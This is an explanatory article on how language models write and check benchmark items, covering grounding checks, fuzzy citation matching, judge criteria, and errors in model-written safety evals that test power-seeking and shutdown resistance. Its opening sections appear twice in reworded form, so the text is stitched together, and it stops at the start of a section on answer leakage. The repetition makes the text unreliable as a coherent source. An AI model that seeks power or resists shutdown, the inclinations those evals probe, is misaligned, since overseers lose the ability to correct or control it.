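# Benchmarks written and checked by language models: what goes wrong in automated question-answer construction

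## How three models build a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude that produce text in reply to text. Each item in a question-answer benchmark has a question, an answer key (the answer the builders recorded as correct), and often a source passage. A grader compares the model's reply to each question with the key, and the model's score is the share of items on which the two match.

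The answer key alone determines which answers count as correct. In a multiple-choice test, a few lines of code compare the model's chosen letter with the letter in the key. Free-text answers are usually graded by another language model, which may be instructed to defer to the key. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026), a benchmark of actuarial problems, forbids the grading model to solve the problem again or argue for a different answer. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point.

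### Why builders automate

Writing items by hand is slow and expensive. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, paid crowdworkers $2.50 to $3.50 for each short scenario about cooperation, then checked every scenario themselves because many contained errors. Models are far cheaper. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, report that their generator, BenchMaker, takes 0.38 minutes and costs $0.005 per item when it uses OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini model. YourBench writes questions from documents its user supplies and checks the quotations that support them. It rebuilt seven subject tests from MMLU, a well-known collection of exam questions, for under $15 in total.

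At these rates, a thousand items cost $5 from BenchMaker and $2,500 to $3,500 from the crowdworkers. The comparison is rough because each of the crowdworkers' scenarios came with several written justifications, which an ordinary exam question does not need, and neither figure includes the researchers' time.

Researchers use these pipelines partly for the price and partly because they can produce new questions on demand. A test stops being useful once the best models answer nearly all of it correctly, which researchers call saturation. In *BENCHAGENTS*, Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) wrote a new test of calendar scheduling because OpenAI's o1-preview had saturated the old one, in which most problems involved two people and a single day. Published questions also tend to end up in the text that developers use to train later models.

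Many specialised fields have never had a benchmark. Schmidt knew of no English-language benchmark that followed the International Actuarial Association's syllabus of more than a hundred learning objectives. Sordo, Du and colleagues at Deutsche Bank (2026) point out in *STELLAR-E* that privacy rules and regulations make real data hard to use in tests, and that benchmarks in languages other than English are scarce.

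### From passage to published item

A pipeline might start with a passage like this one, invented for illustration: "Engineers finished the dam in 1962 and raised it by 8 metres in 1987." Three models turn the passage into a benchmark item. The actor writes, the evaluator accepts or rejects, and the critic scores.

A person or program first chooses the passage. In *ActuBench*, a model turns a learning objective into a search query, a program fetches excerpts from Wikipedia, and a cheap model condenses them into bullet points. The actor works only from these notes, so any error in them passes into the item. *LocalBench* (2025), a test of knowledge about American counties, draws on census tables, news reports and posts from the discussion site Reddit.

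The actor receives the passage and a set of instructions, and returns a question, a key and usually a short rationale. For the dam, it might write "In what year did the dam reach its present height?" with the key 1987. The item is sound because the passage supports only that year, and it is not quite trivial because a careless reader will answer 1962. The instructions can be strict. Schmidt's instructions require that the question have a single defensible answer, that the actor state every assumption the answer depends on, and that it use only knowledge it can trace to the notes.

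*Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) argues that a model can set a test for models as capable as itself because it has information they lack. The actor has the passage in front of it and only needs to turn a sentence into a question, while the tested model gets the question alone and has to answer from memory. The argument is good for facts that the passage states outright, but weaker for questions that need a calculation or an inference, because the actor must then work out the answer itself and can get it wrong.

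Next, the evaluator receives the passage, question and key together, and accepts or rejects the item. It mainly checks grounding, meaning that the passage supports the key. In the dam example, it has to recognise that "present height" refers to the 1987 work, not the 1962 work. The evaluator in *ActuBench* also reads the actor's rationale and looks for three faults: a second reading of the question that would make another answer defensible, a conflict between key and notes, and a missing assumption. In this arrangement, the evaluator never answers the question without first seeing the key. Spotting a mistake is generally easier than avoiding one, but reading a plausible rationale may make the mistake harder to spot.

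Pipelines differ in what they do with a rejected item. Butt and colleagues discard it. *LocalBench* sends it back to the actor with comments, up to three times. Schmidt allows one repair and one more check. An item that fails again stays in the pool with a warning.

The critic then gives each accepted item a quality score, and items below a cut-off are dropped. In *DKL* (2026), a study of how to teach models new knowledge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated each question and key from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and the researchers kept only the 10s. This cut one set from 425 items to 313 and another from 2,269 to 1,554. The critic was not given the passage, so it could not have checked against the text whether the builders in the dam item raised the dam in 1987 or 1977. It could have judged only whether the question was clear and the answer was of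 the right kind.

Other critics check for qualities that have little to do with truth. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026), which takes its items from the abstracts of biology papers, sets separate cut-offs for relevance, clarity and "centrality", meaning that the question is about the paper's main finding and not a detail. The dam item might well fail on centrality if the passage came from an article about fish migration, even though the item would still be sound.

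The surviving items go into the published benchmark. Tested models receive the question and any answer options, but receive the passage only if the test is meant to measure reading. In the fully automatic version of this process, no person reads the items at any stage.

Actor, evaluator and critic are descriptive names for jobs, and the names vary a good deal between papers. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) calls its quality control an "LLM-as-Critic" (large language model as critic). Schmidt has Agents A, B and C, and Butt and colleagues have a generation agent and a verification agent. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), which is about improving answers rather than building tests, the "actor" writes a response and the "critic" comments on it. Some pipelines merge two jobs into one step, and *ActuBench* has no scoring step.

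### One model in three roles, or three models

One model can fill all three roles. BenchMaker uses a single model to write the items, judge them and take the test, and uses its test answers to check the keys. Butt and colleagues run all their agents on GPT-4o. Each role is then a separate request with its own instructions, and the model that evaluates an item has no record of having written it. But its training is the same in every role. If GPT-4o tends to misread a phrase like "present height" when it writes the key, it will tend to misread the phrase in the same way when it checks the key. This is a shared error, in which two models, or one model used twice, make the same mistake on the same item.

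STELLAR-E uses two of Google's Gemini models, one to write and a smaller one to score. Schmidt uses models from two companies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafts the question and answer key, the same model with extended reasoning switched off writes the wrong options, and OpenAI's o3 checks both.

In the *ActuBench* run, o3 rejected roughly three in five drafts at the first check of question and key, and just under half of the sets of wrong options. About three-quarters of the rejected drafts passed after one repair. The rest, around one in six of all items, failed again and stayed in the pool with their warning. Schmidt reports that these rejection rates were substantially higher than any he saw in preliminary trials where the drafting model checked its own work, and takes this as evidence that models are poor at checking their own output. He may be right, but the higher rates do not establish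 this, because an evaluator can reject more items by finding more faults or by objecting to sound ones, and only people who know the right answers can tell which happened. The figures do show that two strong models from different companies disagree about most first drafts.

### How the human share shrank

Programs that write exam questions are older than language models. Early systems rearranged the grammar of a sentence to turn it into a question, and researchers have worked on the problem for more than two decades. Using language models to write whole tests for other language models took off in 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They had one model write test items and another filter them, producing 154 datasets. Most of these asked about a model's inclinations rather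 than facts, such as whether it would like more power or would mind being switched off. The key for such an item marks the answer that displays the behaviour being tested. Crowdworkers who checked samples rated the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

Two years later, *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024), a post from a training programme for safety researchers, re-examined part of this collection, 24,500 questions in 16 categories, about a third of them written by humans. It reported many faults in the model-written items. Some answer options carried notes such as "(CORRECT)" or "PICK THIS". Some items had no question, and others appeared more than ten times. In two categories, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, the entire answer key was reversed.

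An inversion on that scale is hard to reconcile with 90% agreement on labels. Crowdworkers would almost certainly have noticed it, so the swap probably happened after their check, when someone put the files together. Checking a sample of a model's output can't catch errors introduced afterwards.

The post also compared models' responses to the model-written and human-written items. The responses should be similar if both sets measure the same inclination. Claude 3 Haiku's differed by 23 percentage points on average and GPT-3.5's by 14. The widest gap was on power-seeking, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer in 25% of the human-written items and 88% of the model-written ones. The inverted key may explain part of this gap. If the key had not been corrected before the comparison, the true figure for the model-written items would be 12%, and the gap would be 13 points instead of 63.

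A model acting as critic gave the human-written items an average of 7.2 out of 10 and the model-written ones 8.1. I would not rely on these averages, because the critic probably missed some items with swapped labels, which its rubric scored at 3. Two of the 16 model-written categories had their labels inverted. If the critic had caught every item in those two, and the categories were of similar size, the other 14 would have needed an average of about 8.8. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* reports an average of only 8.5 for its own new items, even after the weak ones were removed.

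## How three models build a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare language models. Language models are programs that produce text in reply to text; ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Each item in a question-answer benchmark has a question, an answer key (the answer the builders recorded as correct), and often a source passage. A grader compares the tested model's reply to each question with the key, and the model's score is the share of items on which the two match.

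The answer key is therefore the test's only standard of correctness. In a multiple-choice test, the grader is a few lines of code that compare the model's letter with the key's. For free-text answers, the grader is usually another language model, and builders may require it to follow the key. In *ActuBench*, a benchmark of actuarial problems, Schmidt (2026) forbids the grading model to solve the problem again or argue for a different answer. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point.

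### Why builders automate

Writing items by hand is slow and expensive. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, paid crowdworkers $2.50 to $3.50 for each short scenario about cooperation, then checked every scenario themselves because many contained errors. Models are far cheaper. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, report that their generator, BenchMaker, takes 0.38 minutes and costs $0.005 per item when it uses GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. YourBench is a tool that writes questions from documents its user supplies and checks the supporting quotations. It rebuilt seven subject tests from MMLU, a well-known collection of exam questions, for under $15 in total, or about $2 a subject.

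At these rates, a thousand items cost $5 from BenchMaker and $2,500 to $3,500 from the crowdworkers. The comparison is rough because each crowdworker scenario came with written justifications that an ordinary exam question does not need, and neither figure includes the researchers' time.

Cost is one reason to automate the work. Another is that a test stops being useful once the best models answer nearly all of it correctly, which researchers call saturation. Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024), in *BENCHAGENTS*, built a new test of calendar scheduling because OpenAI's o1-preview had already saturated the old one, in which most problems involved two people and a single day of the week. Published questions also tend to end up in the training data of later models, and a pipeline can produce a new set on demand.

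Many specialised fields have never had a benchmark. Schmidt knew of no English-language benchmark that followed the International Actuarial Association's syllabus, which has more than a hundred learning objectives. In *STELLAR-E*, Sordo, Du and colleagues at Deutsche Bank (2026) point out that privacy rules and regulations make real data hard to use in tests, and that benchmarks are scarce in languages other than English.

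### From passage to published item

The following passage describes an invented dam: "Engineers finished the dam in 1962 and raised it by 8 metres in 1987." A pipeline uses three models to turn this passage into a benchmark item. The actor writes, the evaluator accepts or rejects, and the critic scores.

A person or program first chooses the passage. In *ActuBench*, a model turns a learning objective into a search query, a program fetches excerpts from Wikipedia, and a cheap model condenses them into bullet points. The actor works from these notes rather than the article, so an error in the notes can carry over into the item. *LocalBench* (2025), a test of knowledge about American counties, draws on census data, news reports and Reddit posts.

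The actor receives the passage and instructions, and returns a question, a key and often a short rationale. For the dam it might write, "In what year did the dam reach its present height?", with 1987 as the key. The item is sound because the passage supports only that year, and it is not quite trivial because a careless reader will pick 1962. The instructions can be strict. Schmidt's require a single defensible answer, a statement of every assumption behind it, and no use of knowledge from outside the notes.

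*Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) argues that a model can set a test for models as capable as itself because it sees information they don't. The actor has the passage and only needs to turn a sentence into a question, while the tested model gets only the question and has to supply the answer from memory. The argument is good for facts stated outright in the passage, but weaker for items that need a calculation or an inference, since the actor must then work out the correct answer itself and can get it wrong.

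Next the evaluator receives the passage, the question and the key together, and accepts or rejects the item. It mainly checks grounding, meaning that the passage supports the key. In the dam example, it has to connect "present height" to the 1987 work, not the 1962 work. The evaluator in *ActuBench* also reads the actor's rationale. It looks for a second reading of the question that would make another answer defensible, a conflict between the key and the notes, and a missing assumption. In this arrangement the evaluator never answers the question before seeing the key. Recognising a mistake is generally easier than avoiding one, but here the evaluator also reads a plausible rationale for the mistake.

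Pipelines differ in what they do with a rejected item. Butt and colleagues discard it. *LocalBench* sends it back to the actor with comments, up to three times. Schmidt allows one repair and one recheck. If the item fails again, it stays in the pool with a warning.

The critic then scores each accepted item for quality, and only items that meet a cut-off stay in the set. In *DKL* (2026), a study of how to teach models new knowledge, one of Meta's Llama models rated each question and key from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and the researchers kept only those rated 10. One set shrank from 425 items to 313 and another from 2,269 to 1,554. The researchers gave this critic the question and the key but not the passage. For the dam item, it would have no text to check whether the engineers raised the dam in 1987 or 1977, and could judge only whether the question was clear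 and the answer was of the right kind.

Other critics check for qualities that have little to do with truth. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026), which takes its items from the abstracts of biology papers, sets separate cut-offs for relevance, clarity and "centrality". A question is central if it concerns the paper's main finding rather than a detail. The dam item would fail on centrality if its passage came from an article about fish migration, even though the item would still be sound.

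The surviving items go into the published benchmark. Tested models receive the question and any answer options, and receive the passage only if the test measures reading. When the process is fully automatic, no person reads the items at any stage.

Actor, evaluator and critic are descriptive names for jobs, and the names vary widely between papers. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) calls its quality control an "LLM-as-Critic" (LLM stands for large language model). Schmidt has Agents A, B and C, and Butt and colleagues have a generation agent and a verification agent. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), which is about improving answers rather than building tests, the "actor" writes a response and the "critic" comments on it. Some pipelines merge two of the jobs into one step, and *ActuBench* has no scoring step.

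### One model in three roles, or three models

One model can fill all three roles. BenchMaker uses a single model as writer, judge and test-taker, and uses the test-taker's answers to check the keys. Butt and colleagues run all their agents on GPT-4o. Each role can then be a separate request with its own instructions, so that the model evaluates an item with no record of having written it. But the model has the same training in every role, so if it tends to misread a phrase like "present height" when it writes the key, it will tend to misread it the same way when it checks the key. This is a shared error, in which two models, or one model used twice, make the same mistake on the same item.

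STELLAR-E is somewhere in between, using one of Google's Gemini models to write and a lighter one to score. Schmidt uses models from two companies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafts the question and answer key, the same model with extended reasoning switched off writes the wrong options, and OpenAI's o3 checks both.

In the *ActuBench* run, o3 rejected about three in five drafts when it first checked the question and key, and just under half of the sets of wrong options. About three-quarters of the rejected drafts passed after one repair. The rest, around one in six of all items, failed again and stayed in the pool with their warning. Schmidt reports that these rejection rates were substantially higher than in any preliminary trial where the drafting model checked its own work, and concludes that a model is a poor auditor of its own output. That may be right, but the higher rates don't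 establish it, because an evaluator can reject more items by finding more faults or by objecting to sound ones. Only someone who knows the right answers can tell which happened. The figures do show that two strong models from different companies disagreed about most first drafts.

### How the human share shrank

Researchers have worked on programs that write exam questions for more than two decades. Early systems, which predate today's language models, turned a sentence into a question by rearranging its grammar. Models began to write tests for other models on a large scale in 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They had one model write test items, used another to filter them, and produced 154 datasets. Many of these test a model's inclinations rather than its knowledge,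 such as whether it would like more power or would resist a shutdown. The key for such an item marks the answer that displays the behaviour being tested. Crowdworkers who checked samples rated the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

Two years later, *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024), a post from a training programme for safety researchers, re-examined 24,500 questions from this collection, spread across 16 categories. Humans had written about a third of the questions. The model-written items had many faults. Some answer options carried notes such as "(CORRECT)" or "PICK THIS". Some items had no question, and others appeared more than ten times. In the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories, the entire answer key was reversed.

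With 90% agreement on labels, crowdworkers could hardly have missed an inversion on that scale, so the swap probably happened after their check, when someone put the files together. Checking a sample of what a model writes doesn't catch errors introduced into the files later.

The post also compares the model-written items with the human-written ones. If both measure the same inclination, a model should respond to them similarly. Claude 3 Haiku's responses differed by 23 percentage points on average and GPT-3.5's by 14. The widest gap was on power-seeking, where Haiku showed the behaviour on 25% of the human-written items and 88% of the model-written ones. The inverted key may explain part of this gap. If the key for the model-written items was still inverted during the comparison, Haiku's true rate on them would be 12%, and the gap would be 13 points instead of 63.

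The human-written items were not a reliable standard either. A model acting as critic gave them an average of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the model-written items. These averages are somewhat suspect, because the critic may have missed items with swapped labels, which its rubric scored at 3. If it had caught every such item in two inverted categories out of 16, the other 14 would have needed to average about 8.8 to produce the overall 8.1, assuming categories of equal size. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* reports an average of only 8.5 for its own new items, even after discarding the weak ones. The old datasets are still in use. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a study of how to change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, relies on 36 of the 154 datasets, including the one on power-seeking.

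Chan and colleagues tried harder material in 2023. Their scenarios had to fit an exact structure, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties gains by betraying the other although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Crowdworkers accepted 34% of the prisoner's dilemmas that a GPT-3 model wrote. The researchers kept 58% of those that people wrote, but only after editing them, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Judging the scenarios was no easier than writing them, and up to 85% of faulty prisoner's dilemmas passed as sound.

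BenchAgents keeps people in the process, but they review the plan and the checks rather than each item. A planning agent proposes what the test should vary, such as the number of people in a meeting and its length, and the developers can correct this plan before the items are generated. A generation agent then writes code that produces the items. A verification agent writes the checks, some as code and some as instructions to a model, and the developers review these by hand. For calendar problems, code can check whether any time slot suits everybody, so that part of the verdict does not depend on a model's opinion. BenchAgents produced two sets of 2,000 items, one on calendars and one on writing long texts under constraints. Items that failed any check were discarded. On the calendar set, 93% to 99% of items passed each check. On the writing set, only 73% passed the feasibility check, and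 the failures were often due to contradictory constraints imposed by the generation agent.

Butt and colleagues also compared the model-based checks with the judgments of two annotators on 50 unfiltered items from each set. The checks agreed with the annotators in 86% to 96% of cases for calendars and 76% to 96% for long texts. The paper calls this reliable, and for some checks it is, but the consistency check on calendars looks less reliable. It rejected about 4% of items overall and disagreed with the annotators on 14% of the sample. If the sample resembled the whole set, most of the disagreements were items that the check passed but at least one annotator rejected.

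Sordo and colleagues argue that hand review of this kind does not scale to large datasets, and STELLAR-E removes most of it. People write only a list of question types. Models then propose topics, write the questions and, in a separate step, write the answers. The critic scores each criterion from 1 to 10 in a separate request and averages the scores. Items that average below 8 go back with comments for rewriting. The pipeline discards items that still fail after several attempts and, as a last step, deletes near-duplicates. Tested models scored 5.7% higher on average on the resulting sets than on existing benchmarks, whose real questions were slightly harder, especially for small models.

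The critic has no source passage, so it can check an answer only against its own knowledge. It scores each answer on correctness, relevance, conciseness, completeness and safety, and these scores are averaged, so high scores on the other criteria can make up for an error. Suppose the key for the dam item were wrongly given as 1962, and the critic noticed and gave it 1 for correctness but 10 for everything else. The average would be 8.2, and the item would pass.

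*IRB* (2026) describes three ways to build a benchmark: people write everything, people filter and refine what models write, or models do the whole job. *EvalBuilder* (2026) extends the third from writing items to designing the evaluation. Its research agents need an expensive existing evaluation to start from, and they build a cheaper substitute for it. The substitute counts as good if it ranks models in the same order as the original, including models that the agents had not seen.

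## Grounding: does the source support the answer?

An item is grounded when its source passage supports the answer key. Pipelines test this in different ways, and some call an item grounded after a much weaker check. Grounding requires three conditions. Existence means that the words quoted as evidence appear in the source. Relevance means that those words bear on the question. Entailment means that if those words are true, the key must be correct. Grounding does not require a fourth condition, truth, which means that the key is correct about the world.

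Suppose the actor reads the dam passage ("Engineers finished the dam in 1962 and raised it by 8 metres in 1987") and asks, "How tall is the dam?", with 58 metres as the key. If it quotes "The dam stands 58 metres high" as evidence, the item fails on existence, because the passage contains no such sentence. If it quotes "Engineers finished the dam in 1962", the item fails on relevance, because the quote is in the passage but doesn't mention height. If it quotes "raised it by 8 metres in 1987", the quote is relevant but gives only the increase in height. The dam could be 58 metres tall or 90, so the item fails on entailment.

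The earlier question, "In what year did the dam reach its present height?", meets all three of these conditions with 1987 as the key. The passage entails that key, but the key is still wrong if the engineers did the work in 1977 and the writer of the passage mistyped the year.

An answer can also be true without support from the source. The dam might be 58 metres tall, and the actor might know this from its training, but the item is still defective because nobody can confirm the answer key from the source.

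### How hallucinated grounding arises

Hallucinated grounding means presenting a key as supported by the source when it is not. Majurski and Matuszek (2025) checked for it by hand in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, write items from six free textbooks, then reviewed 20 items in each subject. Of the 120 keys, 111 were correct, but the source fully supported only 104 items. All 20 biology items were fully supported, compared with 14 of the 20 physics items. Most of the ungrounded items had correct keys.

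Answers that the passage did not support usually came from the actor's memory. One chemistry item asked how temperature affects the melting of salt. Answering it required an equation that was not in the passage, but the actor already knew it. A physics item asked what magnetic field an MRI scanner must have, given the voltage it produces in a moving pacemaker lead, and whether the current would disturb the pacemaker. The field strength follows from numbers in the question, but the other half of the answer key, that interference is unlikely, depended on facts about the lead and the scanner that the passage did not give. The reviewers accepted the key as correct, but they could not have confirmed it from the textbook passage alone.

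A more capable actor does not always stay closer to its source. In a separate test, Majurski and Matuszek had Llama-4-Maverick score how closely various models' questions kept to the passage. OpenAI's o4-mini scored below Google's much smaller gemma-3-4b, apparently because it expanded on the text with its own knowledge. Microsoft's phi-4 often added irrelevant material that was not in the passage. These scores call for some caution because Llama-4-Maverick was also one of the actors and gave its own questions a good score.

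An actor can also make a mistake by combining two passages that describe different things. Suppose another page of the same document contains the sentence "The dam supplies the town of Ardle", which refers to a different dam upstream. The actor might ask, "In what year did engineers raise the dam that supplies Ardle?", and give 1987 as the answer. Both quotations are exact, but the item is wrong because the actor treated two dams as one. The risk is greatest for "multi-hop" questions, which require the reader to combine separate parts of a document.

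Dropping a qualification does similar damage. An actor given the sentence "The dam should last another century if the town keeps clearing the silt" might ask how much longer the dam will last and record "a century". The quotation is real and relevant, but the answer key leaves out the condition.

Some questions depend on a text that the tested model never receives. When a question asks what "the study" found, the actor has the study in front of it, but a model given only the question cannot tell which study is meant. Majurski and Matuszek rejected two of their 20 computer science items for this fault. A chemistry item asked whether "the text" mentioned that certain protective films repair themselves. A question can have this fault even when the source fully supports its answer. One physics item asked what "the context" assumed about air resistance. The reviewers marked its key correct and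 supported but called the question degenerate. A tested model could guess zero without seeing the context, because textbook problems usually ignore air resistance.

Other errors arise before the actor starts writing. *YourBench* (2025) converts PDFs, Word files and web pages into plain formatted text, adds descriptions of images, and cuts the result into chunks. If the conversion turns 1987 into 1937, the actor will write an item that matches the converted text but gives the wrong year. If a cut falls after "1962", the next chunk begins "and raised it by 8 metres in 1987", and the actor has to guess what "it" is. *YourBench* reduces this risk by also giving the actor a summary of the whole document. But the summary can introduce errors, and the actor may take a fact from the summary even though the item's quotations have to come from the chunk.

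### YourBench's citation check

The actor in *YourBench* must return exact quotations from the chunk with each question and key. A program then compares each quotation with the chunk using fuzzy string matching, which tolerates small differences. The matching uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one piece of text into another. Since a quotation is usually much shorter than the chunk, the program compares it with the best-fitting stretch of the chunk. The resulting "partial ratio" is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as more characters differ.

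An item's score is the average of the partial ratios of its quotations:

score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

Here N is the number of quotations and each r is one quotation's ratio. An item without quotations scores 0. The pipeline keeps items that score above 0.85, which the developers found to be a good balance between removing ungrounded items and keeping valid ones. It then removes near-duplicate questions.

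The check is good at catching invented quotations. "The dam stands 58 metres high" matches no stretch of the passage closely and would fail. But small changes get through. If the actor misquotes the passage as "raised it by 8 metres in 1977", one character in 29 is wrong and the ratio is about 0.97. Some tolerance is useful because models often alter spaces and punctuation when they copy, but the formula gives a digit no more weight than a comma. An item can also pass with a bad quotation because the check averages the ratios. Two exact quotations and an invented one with a ratio of 0.6 average 0.87, which is enough to pass.

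A builder could fix both problems by requiring numbers to match exactly and applying the threshold to each quotation separately. Neither change would help with a real quotation that doesn't support the key, because the formula uses only the quotations and the chunk, not the question or the key. The quotation "raised it by 8 metres in 1987" gets a perfect score for the question "How tall is the dam?" whether the key is 8 metres, 58 metres or 800 metres.

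The developers also had twenty trained annotators judge a sample of 2,000 questions, with three annotators rating each one. The questions were by many different actors and were all based on documents published after 1 March 2025, so that the actors were unlikely to know the contents already. The annotators judged whether each question was clear, whether it made sense, whether the source was enough to answer it, and whether the quotations were enough. A question counted as valid only if a majority said yes on every criterion. The annotators agreed fairly well, scoring 0.71 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

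On average, about 85% of the questions that passed the filter were valid, so roughly one in seven was still faulty. OpenAI's o3 mini did best with 96%, though its questions were often routine, and Gemma 3 27B reached 93%. Questions could also fail for being unclear, so the failure rate doesn't measure grounding alone. The criteria, as the paper describes them, concern the question and its evidence, so an item could meet them all and still have the wrong answer recorded.

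*YourBench* reports a human check of validity but no model check to compare with it. The paper lists clarity, consistency and answerability among the aims of its automatic filter, but the two filtering stages it describes check only quotations and duplicates.

### Asking a model about entailment

A test of entailment has to take the question and key into account, which in practice requires a model. This task is called natural language inference (NLI). The model classifies a premise as entailing a hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither. For a benchmark item, the premise is the passage, and the hypothesis is the question and key rewritten as a statement, such as "The dam is 58 metres tall." A competent model should label this example "neither" and so reject an item that string matching would give full marks.

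But the model can misread the passage, while a string comparison gives the same result every time. The builder also has to decide how literal the evaluator should be. The dam passage does not strictly entail that the dam reached its present height in 1987, because engineers might have altered it again later. Most readers would accept the inference, but a very literal evaluator would not.

A single verdict can also be too coarse. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that checking only whether the source supports a statement, with two or three possible verdicts, is a poor way to judge citation quality. They are writing about systems that answer people's questions and cite sources, where a citation must do more than support a sentence. A benchmark mainly needs the source to support the answer, but a yes-or-no verdict still fits poorly for a key like the one about the pacemaker, only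 half of which followed from the material. Checking each claim in the key separately would show which half was unsupported.

### Faithfulness and factual correctness

An evaluator's verdict also depends on the criterion it is told to apply. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested this by comparing two criteria for models that judge answers against a short reference answer. Under faithfulness, an answer is faulty if the reference doesn't support every claim in it. Under factual correctness, it is faulty only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific, checkable detail is false. The verdicts differ when an answer adds something true that the reference doesn't support. For example, if the reference is "1987" and a model correctly answers "1987, when engineers added 8 metres", the answer is faulty under faithfulness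 but not under factual correctness.

The researchers took 300 questions from three well-known collections and had three small open models answer each one, which gave 900 answers. One annotator labelled all 900 for factual correctness, consulting outside sources when the reference was not enough to settle a claim, and found 401 faulty and 499 sound. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271.

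Seven models then judged the same answers, once with instructions based on faithfulness and once with instructions based on factual correctness. The table shows their total errors over all 900 answers, treating the main annotator's labels as correct.

| Judge | Sound answers flagged: faithfulness | Sound answers flagged: correctness | Faulty answers missed: faithfulness | Faulty answers missed: correctness |
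|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 65 | 50 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 95 | 48 | 122 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 51 | 61 | 136 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |

GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 sound answers when told to flag any unsupported claim, but only 76 when told to flag just contradictions and false details. Under this second criterion, factual correctness, all seven judges flagged fewer sound answers and missed more faulty ones, and each made fewer errors in total. Claude Opus 4.7 improved least because it had flagged few sound answers to begin with. Llama-3-8B also improved little because it started missing most of the faulty answers.

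The instructions also differed in length and structure, so Valjakka and colleagues tested whether that mattered. Giving GPT-5-mini more structured faithfulness instructions did not improve its agreement with the annotator, and giving it shorter correctness instructions did not reduce that agreement. When they deleted the extra material from answers before GPT-5-mini judged them for faithfulness, the share of sound answers it flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Most of the false alarms were evidently about the additions rather than the main answer.

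A model trained specifically for NLI was stricter than any of the seven. It flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers at its normal setting. The references probably explain many of these errors, since a name or a date can hardly entail a full sentence. The same kind of model should do better with a whole passage as the premise, as in a benchmark pipeline.

These counts are based on factual correctness, which is the wrong standard for an evaluator that checks grounding. Such an evaluator should flag even true claims if the source does not support them. By that standard, GPT-5.4 may have been following its instructions. Claude Opus 4.7, which flagged only 84 sound answers under the same instructions, may have relied on its own knowledge to accept true claims that the source did not support. The study has no human labels for faithfulness, so it does not show which model would make the better evaluator.

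Valjakka and colleagues measured what happens to true claims without support. By definition, a false answer can still be faithful, because faithfulness requires only that the reference support every claim in the answer, whether or not the reference is true. An evaluator told to check only support will therefore pass a false key that the actor copied from a false source, as its instructions require. The study's faithfulness instructions told the judges to treat the reference as the truth and not to use outside knowledge.

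One of the physics items that Majurski and Matuszek checked has this fault. It gives Germany's share of renewable electricity in 2020 as 2.4%, and the question is what a target of 65% by 2030 implies. According to the answer key, the target is extremely challenging because it requires a 27-fold increase. Renewables actually supplied more than 40% of Germany's electricity in 2020, so the share had to grow by about half. The textbook table in the passage lacked some renewable sources. The reviewers noticed this and wrote that the answer was correct only relative to the passage, but they still counted the item among the 111 correct ones.

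The reviewers made the opposite choice on a chemistry item. The answer key correctly gave the protective film on stainless steel as chromium oxide. The reviewers marked it incorrect, partly because the passage mentions only "an oxide layer", although the same sentence explains that the layer forms when chromium corrodes. Even when people do the checking, a count of correct keys can mix judgments of whether the answer is true with judgments of whether the source supports it.

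Instructing the evaluator to check truth as well as support would catch some of these items. It would probably catch the German item, since the real figure is widely known. It helps least with new or obscure documents, which builders choose when they want questions that models have not already seen. The evaluator has no independent information about these documents, and related information from its training may be out of date, so it could reject a correct key. A second source on the same facts would be a better check, if one exists.

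An error in the source matters more in a test of knowledge than in a reading test. A reading question about what the passage states has a sound key even if the passage is mistaken. But if the dam passage misprints the year and the question is used to test knowledge, a model that knows the engineers raised the dam in 1977 loses a point, while a model that learned the misprint from the same web page gains one.

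## Answer leakage: getting the answer without the skill being tested

An item with a correct, fully grounded answer key can still measure the wrong thing if a model can find the answer without the knowledge or reading the item should test. This is called leakage, and it happens in three ways: the wording of the question or options gives the answer away, the model already knows a fact it should have to read, or the item was in the model's training data.

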